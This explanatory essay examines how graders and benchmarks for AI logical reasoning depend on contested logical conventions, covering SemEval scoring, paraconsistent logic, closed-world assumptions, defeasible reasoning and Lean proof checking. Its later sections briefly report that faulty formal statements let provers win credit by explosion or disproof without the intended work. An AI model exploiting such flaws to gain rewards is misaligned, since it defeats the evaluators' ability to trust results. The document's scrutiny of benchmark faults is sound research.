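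If we accept the team's classification and count only the clear errors, accuracy rises from 95.8% to 99.6% on the validation set and from 94.8% to 97.9% on the test set. The seas item suggests that these adjusted figures are slightly too high.

### What one label does to the combined score

Accuracy changes little when a system disagrees with one label out of 191, but the combined score can change enormously. Suppose a solver matches every other label but accepts the bikes argument, and suppose the group of invalid, believable arguments has 47 items. Its accuracy is then 46/47, or 97.87%, in that group and 100% in the other three. Two of the four differences in the content effect are 2.13 points, and the other two are zero:

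- CE = (2.13 + 2.13 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1.06
- combined score = 99.48 / (1 + ln 2.06) = 57.68

One label lowered the solver's score by 42 points. Two entries on the leaderboard that Muhamad and colleagues reproduce have exactly these figures, an accuracy of 99.48% and a combined score of 57.68, though nothing indicates which item they missed. The entry just above them made four errors, for an accuracy of 97.91%, but scored 95.81. The formula gives that score when there is one error in each group, because the errors almost cancel out in the content effect.

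| Disagreements with the key | Accuracy | Content effect | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| One | 99.48% | 1.06 | 57.68 |
| Four, one in each group | 97.91% | 0.02 | 95.81 |
| Four, all in one group | 97.91% | 4.26 | 36.82 |

The Charles University system came 19th of 35 on Subtask 1, with a combined score of 39.08. If the organisers had accepted its answers to the six ambiguous test items, its four clear errors would have left it with a score between about 37 and 96, depending on which groups those errors fell in.

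A disagreement about logic can also show up in the score as a bias towards believable content. Half of the content effect compares valid with invalid arguments, so the effect rises whenever a system favours one verdict, even if believability doesn't influence its answers. A solver that follows modern logic rejects disputed forms that the key marks valid. If it disagreed with the key on two items, one believable and one unbelievable, its content effect would be about 1 and its combined score would fall below 58.

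FregeLogic's results show the same problem on a larger scale. Z3 alone had similar accuracy on believable and unbelievable arguments, whether they were valid (50.5% and 53.9%) or invalid (98.0% and 97.2%). Its content effect was still 26.28, almost entirely because it rejected so many valid arguments.

Random errors have a similar effect. The Charles University team simulated systems that were equally accurate in all four groups and showed that their measured content effect would still usually be above zero. For a system with accuracy *a* (written as a fraction) and *N* items in each group, the expected value is approximately:

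CE ≈ 200 √(*a*(1 − *a*) / π*N*)

With 98% accuracy and 48 items per group, this gives about 2.3, which is enough to bring the combined score below 50. Only four submissions to Subtask 1 had a content effect significantly different from that of an unbiased system. A larger test would help, but the team calculates that even with 1,000 items, one wrong answer would lower an otherwise perfect system's score by more than 15 points.

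Such large swings can mislead researchers who use the score to compare methods. On Subtask 3, Shaikh and colleagues scored 100 with one training recipe and 58.05 after adding a technique meant to make the model's answers more consistent. The two versions differed by one answer out of 192, but they concluded that the addition had "reintroduced the content effect".

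## Contradictory and incomplete premises

Besides existential import, two competent graders can follow different conventions about what follows from contradictory premises and how to treat a statement that the premises leave open. Both problems are common because databases collect conflicting reports and rarely cover everything.

### How a contradiction proves everything

Suppose a warehouse's stock record has two conflicting entries about lamps. By explosion, classical logic can derive any other statement from them, and it needs only two familiar steps:

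1. Lamps are in stock. (entry)
2. Lamps are not in stock. (entry)
3. Lamps are in stock or chairs are in stock. (from line 1)
4. Chairs are in stock. (from lines 2 and 3)

Line 3 uses *addition*, the rule that if a statement is true, so is any "or" statement that includes it as an option. Line 4 uses *disjunctive syllogism*, which infers *Q* from "*P* or *Q*" and "not-*P*". Neither entry is about chairs, and the same steps would prove any other statement.

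Anyone who rejects explosion has to give up part of this argument, and most relevant and paraconsistent logicians give up disjunctive syllogism. Line 2 should rule out lamps and leave chairs, but the record still lists lamps as in stock, and that entry is the only support for line 3. Under a standard that admits inconsistent situations, disjunctive syllogism therefore has a counterexample.

Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap, two founders of relevant logic, also argued that people who reason by elimination usually use "or" in a stronger sense, to mean that if one option fails, the other holds. Addition doesn't establish that stronger claim. Someone who knows only that lamps are in stock has no reason to think that chairs would be in stock if the lamps weren't.

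Other logicians reject addition because line 3 introduces a subject, chairs, that line 1 doesn't contain. A few accept both steps but deny that combining valid steps always produces a valid argument. It doesn't always do so on Strawson's account of syllogisms either.

Classical logicians reply that explosion is harmless. Contradictory premises can't all be true, so explosion never leads from truth to falsehood. Validity also doesn't oblige anyone to believe a conclusion. A clerk who notices the two entries should count the lamps, not infer that there are chairs. They also argue that disjunctive syllogism is too useful to give up everywhere to guard against a case that can't arise.

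This is a strong defence of explosion as an account of what follows from what, but it's less help to a grader. The clerk can correct the record, whereas an automated grader often has to mark conclusions drawn from it as it stands. If the grader uses classical validity alone, it has to accept all of them. Some paraconsistent logicians, such as Graham Priest, believe that a few contradictions are true, but you don't have to agree with them to want a logic that still rules out some conclusions when the data conflict.

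### Belnap's four values

In 1977, Belnap proposed a logic for a computer that has to answer questions from unreliable reports. It keeps track of two separate things about each statement: whether any source has affirmed it and whether any source has denied it. This gives four possible values. Suppose two clerks report on the warehouse:

| Statement | First clerk | Second clerk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
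| Lamps are in stock | Yes | No | Both |
| Desks are in stock | Yes | No report | True only |
| Chairs are in stock | No report | No | False only |
| Rugs are in stock | No report | No report | Neither |

"Both" doesn't mean that lamps are somehow present and absent. It means that the computer has a report each way.

To find the value of "not-*P*", the computer swaps the affirmations and denials of *P*. It counts "*P* or *Q*" as affirmed if at least one part is affirmed, and as denied if both parts are denied. An argument is valid if every possible set of reports that affirms all its premises also affirms its conclusion.

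The table contains a counterexample to disjunctive syllogism. The first clerk affirmed that lamps are in stock, which is enough to affirm "Lamps or chairs are in stock." The second clerk affirmed "Lamps are not in stock." But nobody affirmed that chairs are in stock, so that conclusion doesn't follow, and the conflict about lamps doesn't affect what the computer reports about chairs or desks.

In classical logic, "rugs are in stock or rugs are not in stock" is true whatever the facts, but in Belnap's logic it is not marked true, because neither clerk has reported whether rugs are in stock.

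### Graders that meet inconsistent premises

Contradictory premises cannot all be true in any situation, so a plain solver that searches for a counterexample finds none and marks the argument valid. Given the two entries about lamps, it would accept both "chairs are in stock" and "chairs are not in stock".

Contradictory premises cause a different problem when the answer key has three labels. In one task from *Reasoning Core* (2025), a training environment, a theorem prover determines whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The model must answer with exactly one of "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". In classical logic, an inconsistent premise both entails and contradicts every hypothesis, so the first two labels are both correct. Unless the generator excludes such premises, the reward depends on which label the program checks first.

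Many dataset builders exclude contradictory premises. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, generated small sets of facts and rules in English and discarded the inconsistent ones. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, exclude any question about a statement that the rules prove and the facts deny, because they want to test missing information separately from conflict. Exclusion keeps the labels clear, but a good score then doesn't show how a model handles conflicting premises.

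FregeLogic, the SemEval system that uses a solver to settle close votes, falls back on the language models' majority vote if a consistency check shows that the premises conflict. The verdict then depends on whatever convention the language models follow. Akinfaderin and Diallo added the check to stop explosion from producing false "valid" verdicts, and it applied to only one of their 960 items.

Even the consistency check depends on existential import. "All unicorns are hairy" and "no unicorns are hairy" are consistent on the modern reading, but they contradict each other once FregeLogic's intended existence clauses are added. A grader can classify the same pair of premises as consistent or contradictory, depending on how it translates "all" and "no".

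*Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead gives contradictions their own label, "paradox", which applies when the premises prove both a statement and its negation. In the paper's example, the premises state that Bob is not round, but a chain of rules proves that he is. Paradoxes make up a quarter of the main dataset. Tian and colleagues added them to make models search for at least two lines of proof, and they say such cases are uncommon in ordinary texts.

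If "prove" in the definition means prove in classical first-order logic, the contradictory premises about Bob also prove both that Anna is tall and that she isn't. Every statement then becomes a paradox, so the label describes the premises rather than the particular statement. But Tian and colleagues restrict the reasoning to moving forward from facts through rules, and they describe filtering out "paradox propositions" one by one. Such a procedure can confine the conflict to Bob's roundness, which makes the answer key paraconsistent in practice, although they present the task as first-order logic.

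Human annotators can blur the same distinction. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) identifies two reasons for choosing "neutral" when comparing two sentences. An annotator may find no strong reason for either "entailment" or "contradiction", or strong reasons for both. These correspond to Belnap's "neither" and "both", and the paper argues that they are irreconcilable. A grader trained on a single "neutral" label can't tell whether to ask for more evidence or resolve a conflict in what it already has.

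### A judge that verifies and refutes separately

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, distinguish contradictory from incomplete premises by asking a language model, in separate prompts, whether it can verify each claim and whether it can refute it. The program repeats each question, takes the majority answer and stores the pair of results so that they can't change during a proof. It then passes them to a paraconsistent reasoner. The model could neither verify nor refute the claim that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it.

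The reasoner uses a logic called analytic containment, which rejects both addition and disjunctive syllogism. It also allows for a question that gets no usable answer, but this never happened in 14,400 evaluations, so each of those results is one of Belnap's four values.

Allen and colleagues tested the two-question method on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two factual benchmarks, GPQA and SimpleQA. They used six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared the method with asking once whether the answer was true or false. The two-question judge gave a definite verdict only when it could either verify the answer or refute it, but not both. Its macro-F1 score, which balances performance on true and false answers, averaged 0.062 higher than the single-question judge's. For the larger models on SimpleQA, the score rose from 0.657 with one question to 0.736 with two.

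The new method gave no verdict on 41% to 50% of the pairs and used roughly twice as many tokens per evaluation. Its score covers only the pairs it judged, while the single-question judge had to answer every one, so skipping hard questions could account for some of the gain. A fairer baseline would let the single-question judge skip the same number of pairs.

Which of the four values a claim gets also depends on the model. On SimpleQA with one type of prompt, GPT models both verified and refuted 59.0% of claims and did neither for almost none. Claude models did both for 19.6% and neither for 30.4%. The claims were the same, so conflicting evidence can't fully explain the "both" results. Many may come from a model's tendency to answer yes to whichever question it gets.

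The method is more convincing as a way to find errors in a database. Allen and colleagues built a database of 28 rules about drugs and 200 statements about particular medicines. They deliberately made some rules false, including one that classifies benzodiazepines (sedatives such as Valium) as non-addictive. The program derived 712 more statements, and GPT-4o checked them and found 92 conflicts, including 25 opioids that the rules implied were non-addictive.

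In classical logic, any one of those conflicts would have made every statement about every drug provable. The paraconsistent reasoner marked the disputed statements and kept the rest usable, so it could still apply the rule that ibuprofen is a painkiller despite the conflict over whether it is safe for the heart. But the planted errors contradicted well-known medical facts, which makes the test fairly easy. The "sound and complete" in the title applies to the reasoning from the model's answers, and Allen and colleagues state clearly that it doesn't guarantee those answers are true.

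### False or unknown

Premises can also be perfectly consistent and leave a question open. Clark and colleagues give an example with these facts and rules, reworded here:

- Alan is blue, rough and young.
- Bob is big and round.
- Charlie is big, blue and green.
- Dave is green and rough.
- Anyone big is rough.
- Anyone both young and round is kind.
- Anyone both big and round is blue.
- Anyone rough is green.

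Bob is big, so he is rough, and therefore green. To show that he is kind, a reasoner would need to know that he is young, and nothing establishes that. Clark and colleagues label "Bob is kind" false because they make the *closed-world assumption*, under which any statement that can't be proved is false. Under the *open-world assumption*, a statement is false only if its negation can be proved, so the label becomes "unknown".

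| Statement | Closed-world label | Open-world label |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is green | True | True |
| Bob is kind | False | Unknown |
| Bob is not kind | True | Unknown |

Each assumption suits some sources. A traveller can conclude that there is no train at 3 a.m. if a complete railway timetable doesn't list one, but a detective shouldn't conclude that there was no red car just because a witness didn't mention one. The example about Bob doesn't show which kind of source it is.

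*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) created versions of the dataset for both the closed-world and open-world assumptions, each labeled accordingly. Models learned either assumption from examples. On questions with no proof, where the choice of assumption matters, the largest model matched 99.6% of the closed-world labels and 99.4% of the open-world ones. Near-perfect accuracy on either version is therefore good evidence that a model has learned the dataset's assumption, but not that the assumption is right for other texts.

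Tafjord and colleagues also found theories in the original data with more than one acceptable set of answers. For example, a theory might contain the rules "if Ann is not kind, then Bob is kind" and "if Bob is not kind, then Ann is kind", where "not" means "not provable". Treating either person as not kind makes the other kind, so two sets of answers are acceptable. Clark and colleagues had meant to exclude such circular uses of "not", but a bug let a few through. Tafjord and colleagues regenerated the data to remove them.

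Open-world labels can differ from classical ones. Suppose all rough people are green and Erin is not green. In classical logic, it follows that Erin is not rough. But in *ProofWriter*, a conclusion has to be a stated fact or the result of applying a rule forwards, so "Erin is rough" would be unknown. A classical theorem prover used to check the dataset's answer key would therefore mark some "unknown" labels wrong, although they are right by the dataset's definition.

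### The same record under three rules

Belardinelli and colleagues tested whether models can switch between these assumptions when the prompt states which one to use. One record in *ClosureBench* shows that Service F has passed its unit tests. A rule permits deployment if a service has passed its tests and has approval. The record has no entry about approval, so the answer to whether Service F may be deployed is "unknown" in the open-world version and "false" in the closed-world one.

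A third version uses a *local* closed-world assumption, in which the prompt lists the properties for which the record is complete, and missing entries count as false only for those. If "may deploy" is on the list, the answer is "false". Listing only "has approval" would establish that Service F lacks approval, but it wouldn't justify answering "false", because the rule gives one sufficient route to deployment and doesn't rule out others.

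The benchmark has 320 scenarios, each in all three versions. In 192 of them the right answer changes with the assumption. The table shows average results over three runs, including the share of those 192 on which a model got all three versions right:

| Model | All questions | All three versions right | Local rule, property listed | Local rule, property not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86% | 99.31% | 99.65% | 100.00% |
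| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59% | 78.47% | 56.95% | 100.00% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61% | 77.43% | 62.15% | 100.00% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31% | 68.75% | 49.65% | 100.00% |
| Mistral Small | 80.38% | 27.60% | 31.60% | 31.25% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18% | 18.23% | 4.51% | 52.43% |

Overall accuracy hides much of the problem. A program that always treats missing information the same way scores 70% without getting all three versions of any of the 192 scenarios right, and Llama 4 Scout did only slightly better than that overall. (Belardinelli and colleagues report 90% for a second fixed program that also got none of the 192 fully right, but such a program could score at most 80%.)

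Mistral Medium made about 42 errors per run, and about 41 of them came from the local rule when the property was listed. Models often answered "unknown" in these cases, even though the prompt told them to treat the missing entry as false. These answers differ from o3's "undetermined" answers on the traditional square, where the prompt didn't specify whether classes could be empty. They are mistakes, because the standard was explicit and Llama 4 Maverick's nearly perfect score suggests that the questions were clear.

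Incomplete premises also affect decisions. When Belardinelli and colleagues asked models to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, Mistral Medium asked for more information in 23% of the cases it should have denied because an entry was missing. DeepSeek V4 Flash made the opposite mistake in a test with one complete source and one partial source, treating about 30% of the gaps in partial sources as evidence that something was false.

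### Rules with exceptions

Closed-world reasoning is *non-monotonic*, meaning that adding a premise can overturn a conclusion. If someone adds "Bob is young" to the example, "Bob is kind" becomes provable, and the earlier conclusion that Bob is not kind no longer holds. In classical logic, extra premises can only add conclusions.

Much everyday reasoning is non-monotonic because it relies on defaults, such as "birds normally fly". Most people told that Tweety is a bird would conclude that Tweety flies, and would withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. One standard for such inferences tests the conclusion only in the most normal situations that fit the premises. Adding the premise that Tweety is a penguin rules out the situations in which Tweety is a typical bird, so the test has to use different ones. By the classical standard, the first conclusion was never valid,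 because "normally" allows exceptions.

The closed-world assumption can produce defaults by itself. Tafjord and colleagues describe a small set of rules, based on a problem from John McCarthy, in which normal birds can fly and wounded birds are abnormal. A closed-world reasoner concludes that a bird can fly if nothing proves that it is abnormal. An open-world reasoner would first need evidence that the bird is normal.

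*LogicBench* (2024) includes default reasoning among its 25 inference patterns and adapts many of its non-monotonic examples from a 1989 collection by Vladimir Lifschitz. In one example, heavy blocks are normally on the table, and at least one of blocks A and B is not. The expected conclusions are that block C is on the table and that exactly one of A and B is off it. The second conclusion comes from assuming as few exceptions as possible. A more cautious reasoner could accept the conclusion about C and leave open whether A and B are both off the table.

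In another of the benchmark's patterns, witnesses give conflicting reports and the more reliable one should be believed. But in the printed example, John reports that a car is in the driveway and Sara replies that it isn't in the garage, so both can be right. The conflict may have been lost when GPT-3.5 rewrote the formal templates as stories. The evaluation found that GPT-4 and other models of the time struggled with complex reasoning and negation.

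Tachmazidis, Batsakis and Antoniou (2024), in *Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used a specific system called defeasible logic, in which some rules can defeat others. To prevent models from relying on background knowledge, the questions concern membership of an imaginary species, the Arkons. One pattern has this form:

- A is typically an Arkon.
- B is typically an Arkon.
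- If A is an Arkon, then typically B is not an Arkon.

Nothing opposes the conclusion that A is an Arkon. The rules about B conflict and neither has priority, so defeasible logic yields no conclusion about B. Raymond Reiter's default logic instead yields two acceptable sets of beliefs, one in which B is an Arkon and one in which B isn't. A credulous reasoner may adopt either set, while a sceptical one accepts only what both sets share. So asking for non-monotonic reasoning still doesn't determine the answer key.

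GPT-4o answered 25 of 32 questions correctly by the standard of defeasible logic. It got all four questions wrong in a longer version of this pattern, and all four right in a pattern whose rules had explicit priorities. The contrast is suggestive, but it rests on eight questions and one model from 2024. Tachmazidis and colleagues also say that the individual in some of their cases "is not an Arkon", although the logic establishes only that membership can't be proved. Their question, "Is A0000000 an Arkon?", could therefore be answered "no" or "unknown", as could the question about Bob's kindness.

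More recent evidence is limited. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored low on the non-monotonic test that Jiang and colleagues compared with IIBench, but the score alone can't distinguish failures to handle exceptions from disagreements with the answer key.

Direct tests in other named non-classical logics seem rare. *Multi-LogiEval* (2024) covers "classical and non-classical logic", but its non-classical part is non-monotonic reasoning. Average accuracy in that study fell from about 68% on one-step problems to about 43% on five-step ones. LogicNLI adds a label for paradoxes but never requires models to use a paraconsistent logic, and Allen and colleagues' program applies such a logic to a model's answers after the model has given them. None of these tests has a model judge the argument about lamps and chairs twice, once by classical logic and once by Belnap's. That comparison would show whether the model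 can follow a stated logic that differs from its usual one.

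## Proof assistants as graders

A grader can follow one logic exactly only if someone writes down all of that logic's rules, as the developers of proof assistants such as Lean do. Researchers often use Lean to train and test AI provers. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, also created Z3, the solver in FregeLogic.

A Lean user first states a theorem, which becomes the goal. Commands called *tactics* then break the goal into smaller goals until nothing is left to prove. For example, to prove "*Q* and *P*" from "*P* and *Q*", the user can apply one tactic to split the goal into *Q* and *P*, and others to prove each part from the premise. Lean expands the tactics into a complete proof and passes it to the *kernel*, a small program that accepts the proof only if every inference follows the rules. Because the kernel checks every proof, even a long and complicated tactic can't get a faulty one accepted.

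This checking can catch errors that people miss. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, formalized in Lean. The proof needed a function that never gives two inputs the same output, but ChatGPT's function sometimes did. The mathematicians noticed this only after Aristotle had finished the formalization. They translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked.

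### Lean's verdict as a reward

The kernel's result can also be used as a reward in training. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) gives one of two rewards, depending on whether Lean validates the whole proof. A proof that takes too long to check counts as a failure, even if it is valid.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, also score individual tactics. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof and all its tactics score 1. If Lean rejects it, the proof scores 0, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and every tactic from the first error onwards scores −0.1. Later tactics get the lower score even if Lean reports no error in them, because they build on a failed step.

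Training combines two advantages. The whole-proof advantage uses the formula from the first section, which compares each attempt with the others in its group. The tactic advantage is the tactic's score minus the share of attempts that succeeded, and it applies only to the first token of the tactic, which is usually its name. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a theorem and one succeeds:

| Tactic | Whole-proof advantage | Tactic advantage | Total at the first token |
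|---|---|---|---|
| In the accepted proof | +1.73 | 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 | +2.48 |
| In a rejected proof, before the first error | −0.58 | −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30 | −0.88 |
| In a rejected proof, from the first error onwards | −0.58 | −0.10 − 0.25 = −0.35 | −0.93 |

A sound step in a failed proof therefore becomes less likely too, though slightly less so than a faulty one.

The gains were modest. With 64 attempts per problem, a 7B model's score on miniF2F, a set of high-school-level problems, rose from 56.7% to 59.2%, compared with about 57.9% when training used only the whole-proof reward. Its score barely changed on the undergraduate problems in ProofNet. Stronger systems now solve more than 99% of miniF2F.

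Kim and Yun also found that a limit of 10 or 15 seconds for checking each proof sometimes worked better than 30, perhaps because it favoured concise proofs. A reward like theirs can therefore affect a model's style, but it doesn't depend on which logical principles an accepted proof uses.

### Lean's three standard axioms

Lean's core rules are constructive. To prove "*P* or *Q*", a user has to prove one of the two, and to prove that something exists, a user has to supply an example. Mathematicians usually work with three further axioms, which Lean's *Axioms* lists under these names:

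- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal, so either can replace the other.
- `Quot.sound`: related objects become equal when a user groups them together, as a clock treats 1:00 and 13:00 as the same hour.
- `Classical.choice`: if a collection has a member, this axiom supplies one, without giving any method for finding it.

Excluded middle, the classical law that "*P* or not-*P*" holds for every statement *P*, follows from these axioms, so it isn't on the list. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the textbook published by Lean's developers, gives the argument, known as Diaconescu's theorem. Let *U* contain every statement *x* for which "*x* = True or *P*" holds, and let *V* contain every *x* for which "*x* = False or *P*" holds. *U* contains True and *V* contains False, so neither is empty, and the choice axiom gives a member *u* of *U* and a member *v* of *V*.

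1. Either *u* is True and *v* is False, so they differ, or *P* holds.
2. If *P* holds, *U* and *V* have the same members, so they are equal and the axiom picks the same member from both.
3. So if *u* and *v* differ, *P* does not hold.
4. So *P* holds or it doesn't.

The Lean command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the proof relies on, including those it inherits from other theorems. It also exposes unfinished proofs. If a user fills a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, Lean continues as if the gap had been proved, but `sorryAx` appears in the list.

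Even simple proofs can use all three of Lean's standard axioms. An example in Lean's reference manual defines a program that takes a whole number and returns it if it is odd, or the next number if it is even. The proof that the result is always odd considers the two cases separately, using a tactic that relies on excluded middle. `Classical.choice` therefore appears in the list of axioms the proof uses, although constructivists also accept that every whole number is either odd or even.

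According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, uses the axiom of choice freely, and the project doesn't aim to be a test bed for constructive mathematics. Choice is also optional in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. Rocq's *Library Stdlib.Logic.ClassicalFacts* studies excluded middle as an added assumption. Mulligan (2015) notes in *Adventures in Formalization 4* that Coq had both classical and constructive versions of the real numbers.

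### Two proofs about irrational powers

A number is rational if it is a fraction of two whole numbers, and √2 is not. A well-known short proof uses √2 to show that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational:

1. Either √2^√2 is rational or it isn't.
2. If it is rational, √2 raised to the power √2 is an example.
3. If it isn't, raise it to the power √2. The result is (√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2, which is rational, so this is an example.
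4. In both cases there is an example.

An intuitionist rejects line 1. In intuitionistic logic, asserting "*P* or not-*P*" requires a proof of *P* or a proof of not-*P*, and the argument includes neither. A reader who follows the argument still doesn't know which of the two examples works. The Gelfond–Schneider theorem, from 1934, implies that √2^√2 is irrational, so the second example works, but the short proof doesn't use that theorem, which is much harder to prove.

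There is also a constructive proof, which uses log₂ 9, the power to which 2 must be raised to give 9:

√2^(log₂ 9) = 2^(½ × log₂ 9) = √9 = 3

To see that log₂ 9 is irrational, suppose it equals *m*/*n*, where *m* and *n* are positive whole numbers. Then 2^*m* = 9^*n*, which is impossible because the left side is even and the right side is odd. Intuitionists accept this proof because it refutes an assumption by deriving a contradiction from it. They object only to concluding *P* from a refutation of not-*P*.

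A grader can use the same answer key for both logics when checking whether the theorem is true. It needs a separate key for each logic when marking the lines of the short proof, because line 1 is correct in classical logic but unjustified in intuitionistic logic.

### Brouwer's objection and the classical reply

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer began the attack on excluded middle in 1908. He thought that mathematics consists of mental constructions, so a statement is true only if someone has a construction that proves it. He accepted excluded middle for finite collections, where people can check every case, but thought mathematicians had extended it to infinite ones without justification. For example, someone looking for a hundred consecutive sevens in the decimal digits of π can get an answer for the first million digits by checking them all, but a search of all the digits will end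 only if the run exists, so searching can never establish that it doesn't.

Classical mathematicians reply that this confuses truth with knowledge. In their view, the digits of π are fixed, so the run is either there or not, whether or not anyone can prove it. They also point to how much mathematicians would lose by giving up the law, which David Hilbert compared to taking the telescope away from an astronomer. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* describes a more practical compromise, in which people write programs constructively but use any classical method to reason about them.

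Classical proofs are often shorter and cover more, as the √2 example shows. But a constructive proof that something exists also contains a way to find it, which matters to someone who wants to run the result as a program.

In 1933, Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen independently found a way to translate classical results into intuitionistic ones. In this version, *A′* is the translation of *A*:

| Classical statement | Double-negation translation |
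|---|---|
| A simple statement *P* | not-not-*P* |
| Not *A* | not *A′* |
| *A* and *B* | *A′* and *B′* |
| If *A*, then *B* | if *A′*, then *B′* |
| *A* or *B* | it is not the case that *A′* and *B′* are both false |
| *A* holds for every *x* | *A′* holds for every *x* |
| *A* holds for some *x* | it is not the case that *A′* is false for every *x* |

Whenever classical logic proves a conclusion from some premises, intuitionistic logic proves the translated conclusion from the translated premises. The translation turns excluded middle into the claim that a statement and its negation are not both false, which intuitionistic logic can prove.

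The theorem about irrational powers becomes "It is not the case that every irrational number raised to an irrational power is irrational." The calculation in the short proof is enough to prove this. Suppose every such power were irrational. Then √2^√2 would be irrational, and so would (√2^√2)^√2. But that number is 2, so the supposition is false. An intuitionist can accept every step, because the argument never splits into cases.

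Classical mathematicians can read intuitionistic proofs without translation, since every rule of intuitionistic logic is also valid in classical logic. To preserve the stronger meaning of an intuitionistic existence proof, they can add that there is a method for finding the example.

The translation works for pure logic and arithmetic, but it can't convert all of Mathlib, because intuitionistic principles don't in general prove the translated axiom of choice. Brouwer's theory of the real numbers also includes principles that contradict classical mathematics.

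### Grading by the list of axioms

A grader that used Lean's list of the axioms a proof uses to reward only constructive proofs would reject many proofs whose main idea is constructive. If someone formalized both √2 arguments with Mathlib's real numbers, both lists would almost certainly include `Classical.choice`, because the library uses it widely.

The list of axioms a proof relies on can also change when the proof doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line proof about even numbers that relies on `propext` and `Quot.sound` in Lean 4.35.0. In version 4.36.0, the same line also relies on `Classical.choice`, because Lean finds a different library proof for one of its steps. A grader that rewarded only proofs without `Classical.choice` would have started rejecting this one after a routine update.

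### Division by zero

A proof's meaning also depends on how Lean's libraries define ordinary operations. A Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type, even where mathematicians leave the result undefined. Division by zero, for example, returns 0. Subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0.

These conventions make some surprising statements provable, such as "There is a real number *x* such that 1/*x* = 0." In ordinary mathematics no number has a reciprocal of 0, but in Lean *x* = 0 satisfies the equation. Some familiar rules also fail. For natural numbers, (*m* − *n*) + *n* should equal *m*, but (2 − 3) + 3 is 3 in Lean.

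The convention makes the rule (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *a*/*c* + *b*/*c* hold for every *c*, so users don't have to prove each time that *c* isn't zero. In *Division and Mod by 0*, a forum discussion about the same convention in Rocq, one contributor argues that it doesn't weaken a proof, because the formula has to hold in the zero case as well as the usual ones. That is right for a claim about every number, but not for a claim that a number with some property exists, because the added case may be the only example, as *x* = 0 is for 1/*x* = 0.

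Other designs avoid the invented value. Mulligan explains that division in Agda requires a proof that the denominator isn't zero, though Agda can sometimes find that proof automatically. Some logicians propose a third truth value for statements with undefined parts, an approach that resembles Strawson's treatment of statements about empty classes. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, objects that adding a third truth value would give up classical logic without gaining the technical benefits of intuitionistic logic.

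Careful authors can also work around the convention. *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (2026) presents a conjecture that AxiomProver, an AI system, proved in Lean. The formal statement involves the difference between two natural numbers, so its authors deliberately did the subtraction in the integers, where the result can be negative.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel can't detect that a formal statement differs from what its author meant. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

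Nobody could prove that version, but a model might get credit for disproving it. In a benchmark from Epoch AI, a model has to prove either a conjecture or its negation. If the false version of Fermat's theorem appeared in a test with that rule, the counterexample of zeros and threes would earn full marks.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, including 398 faults that Lean could certify, such as false statements and contradictory premises. Many problems appear in several variants, so these totals overstate the number of distinct faults.

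In one of the faulty problems, the formal version required that no number smaller than *N* be a period of a repeating sequence, meaning a distance after which the sequence repeats. But the definition counted 0 as a period of every sequence, which contradicted the requirement. Anyone could then prove the conclusion by explosion, without doing the intended mathematics. Switching to intuitionistic logic wouldn't help, because it accepts explosion too.

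Another of their examples shows how the choice of axioms affects what counts as a fault. Given a linear map *T* on a vector space *V*, a ProofNet exercise asks for a subspace on which *T* sends only the zero vector to zero but still takes every value that it takes on *V*. The textbook assumes that *V* is finite-dimensional. The Lean version omits this assumption, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe as necessary for the theorem. With the axiom of choice, however, the theorem also holds in infinitely many dimensions, so the Lean version is unfaithful to the textbook but true by Mathlib's usual standard. Without that axiom, the general version isn't provable.

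AI systems prove and disprove faulty statements in practice. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 formal statements that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove. When people inspect its successes, they mostly find errors in the statements. Contributors have fixed 291 such errors, found by various methods, and now run AlphaProof on new submissions to catch others.

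In November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to prove the collection's version of Erdős Problem 124. In the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy". The statement turned out to include an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't need it. Alexeev later agreed that Aristotle had solved a version of the problem and that the version in a 1996 paper was still open.

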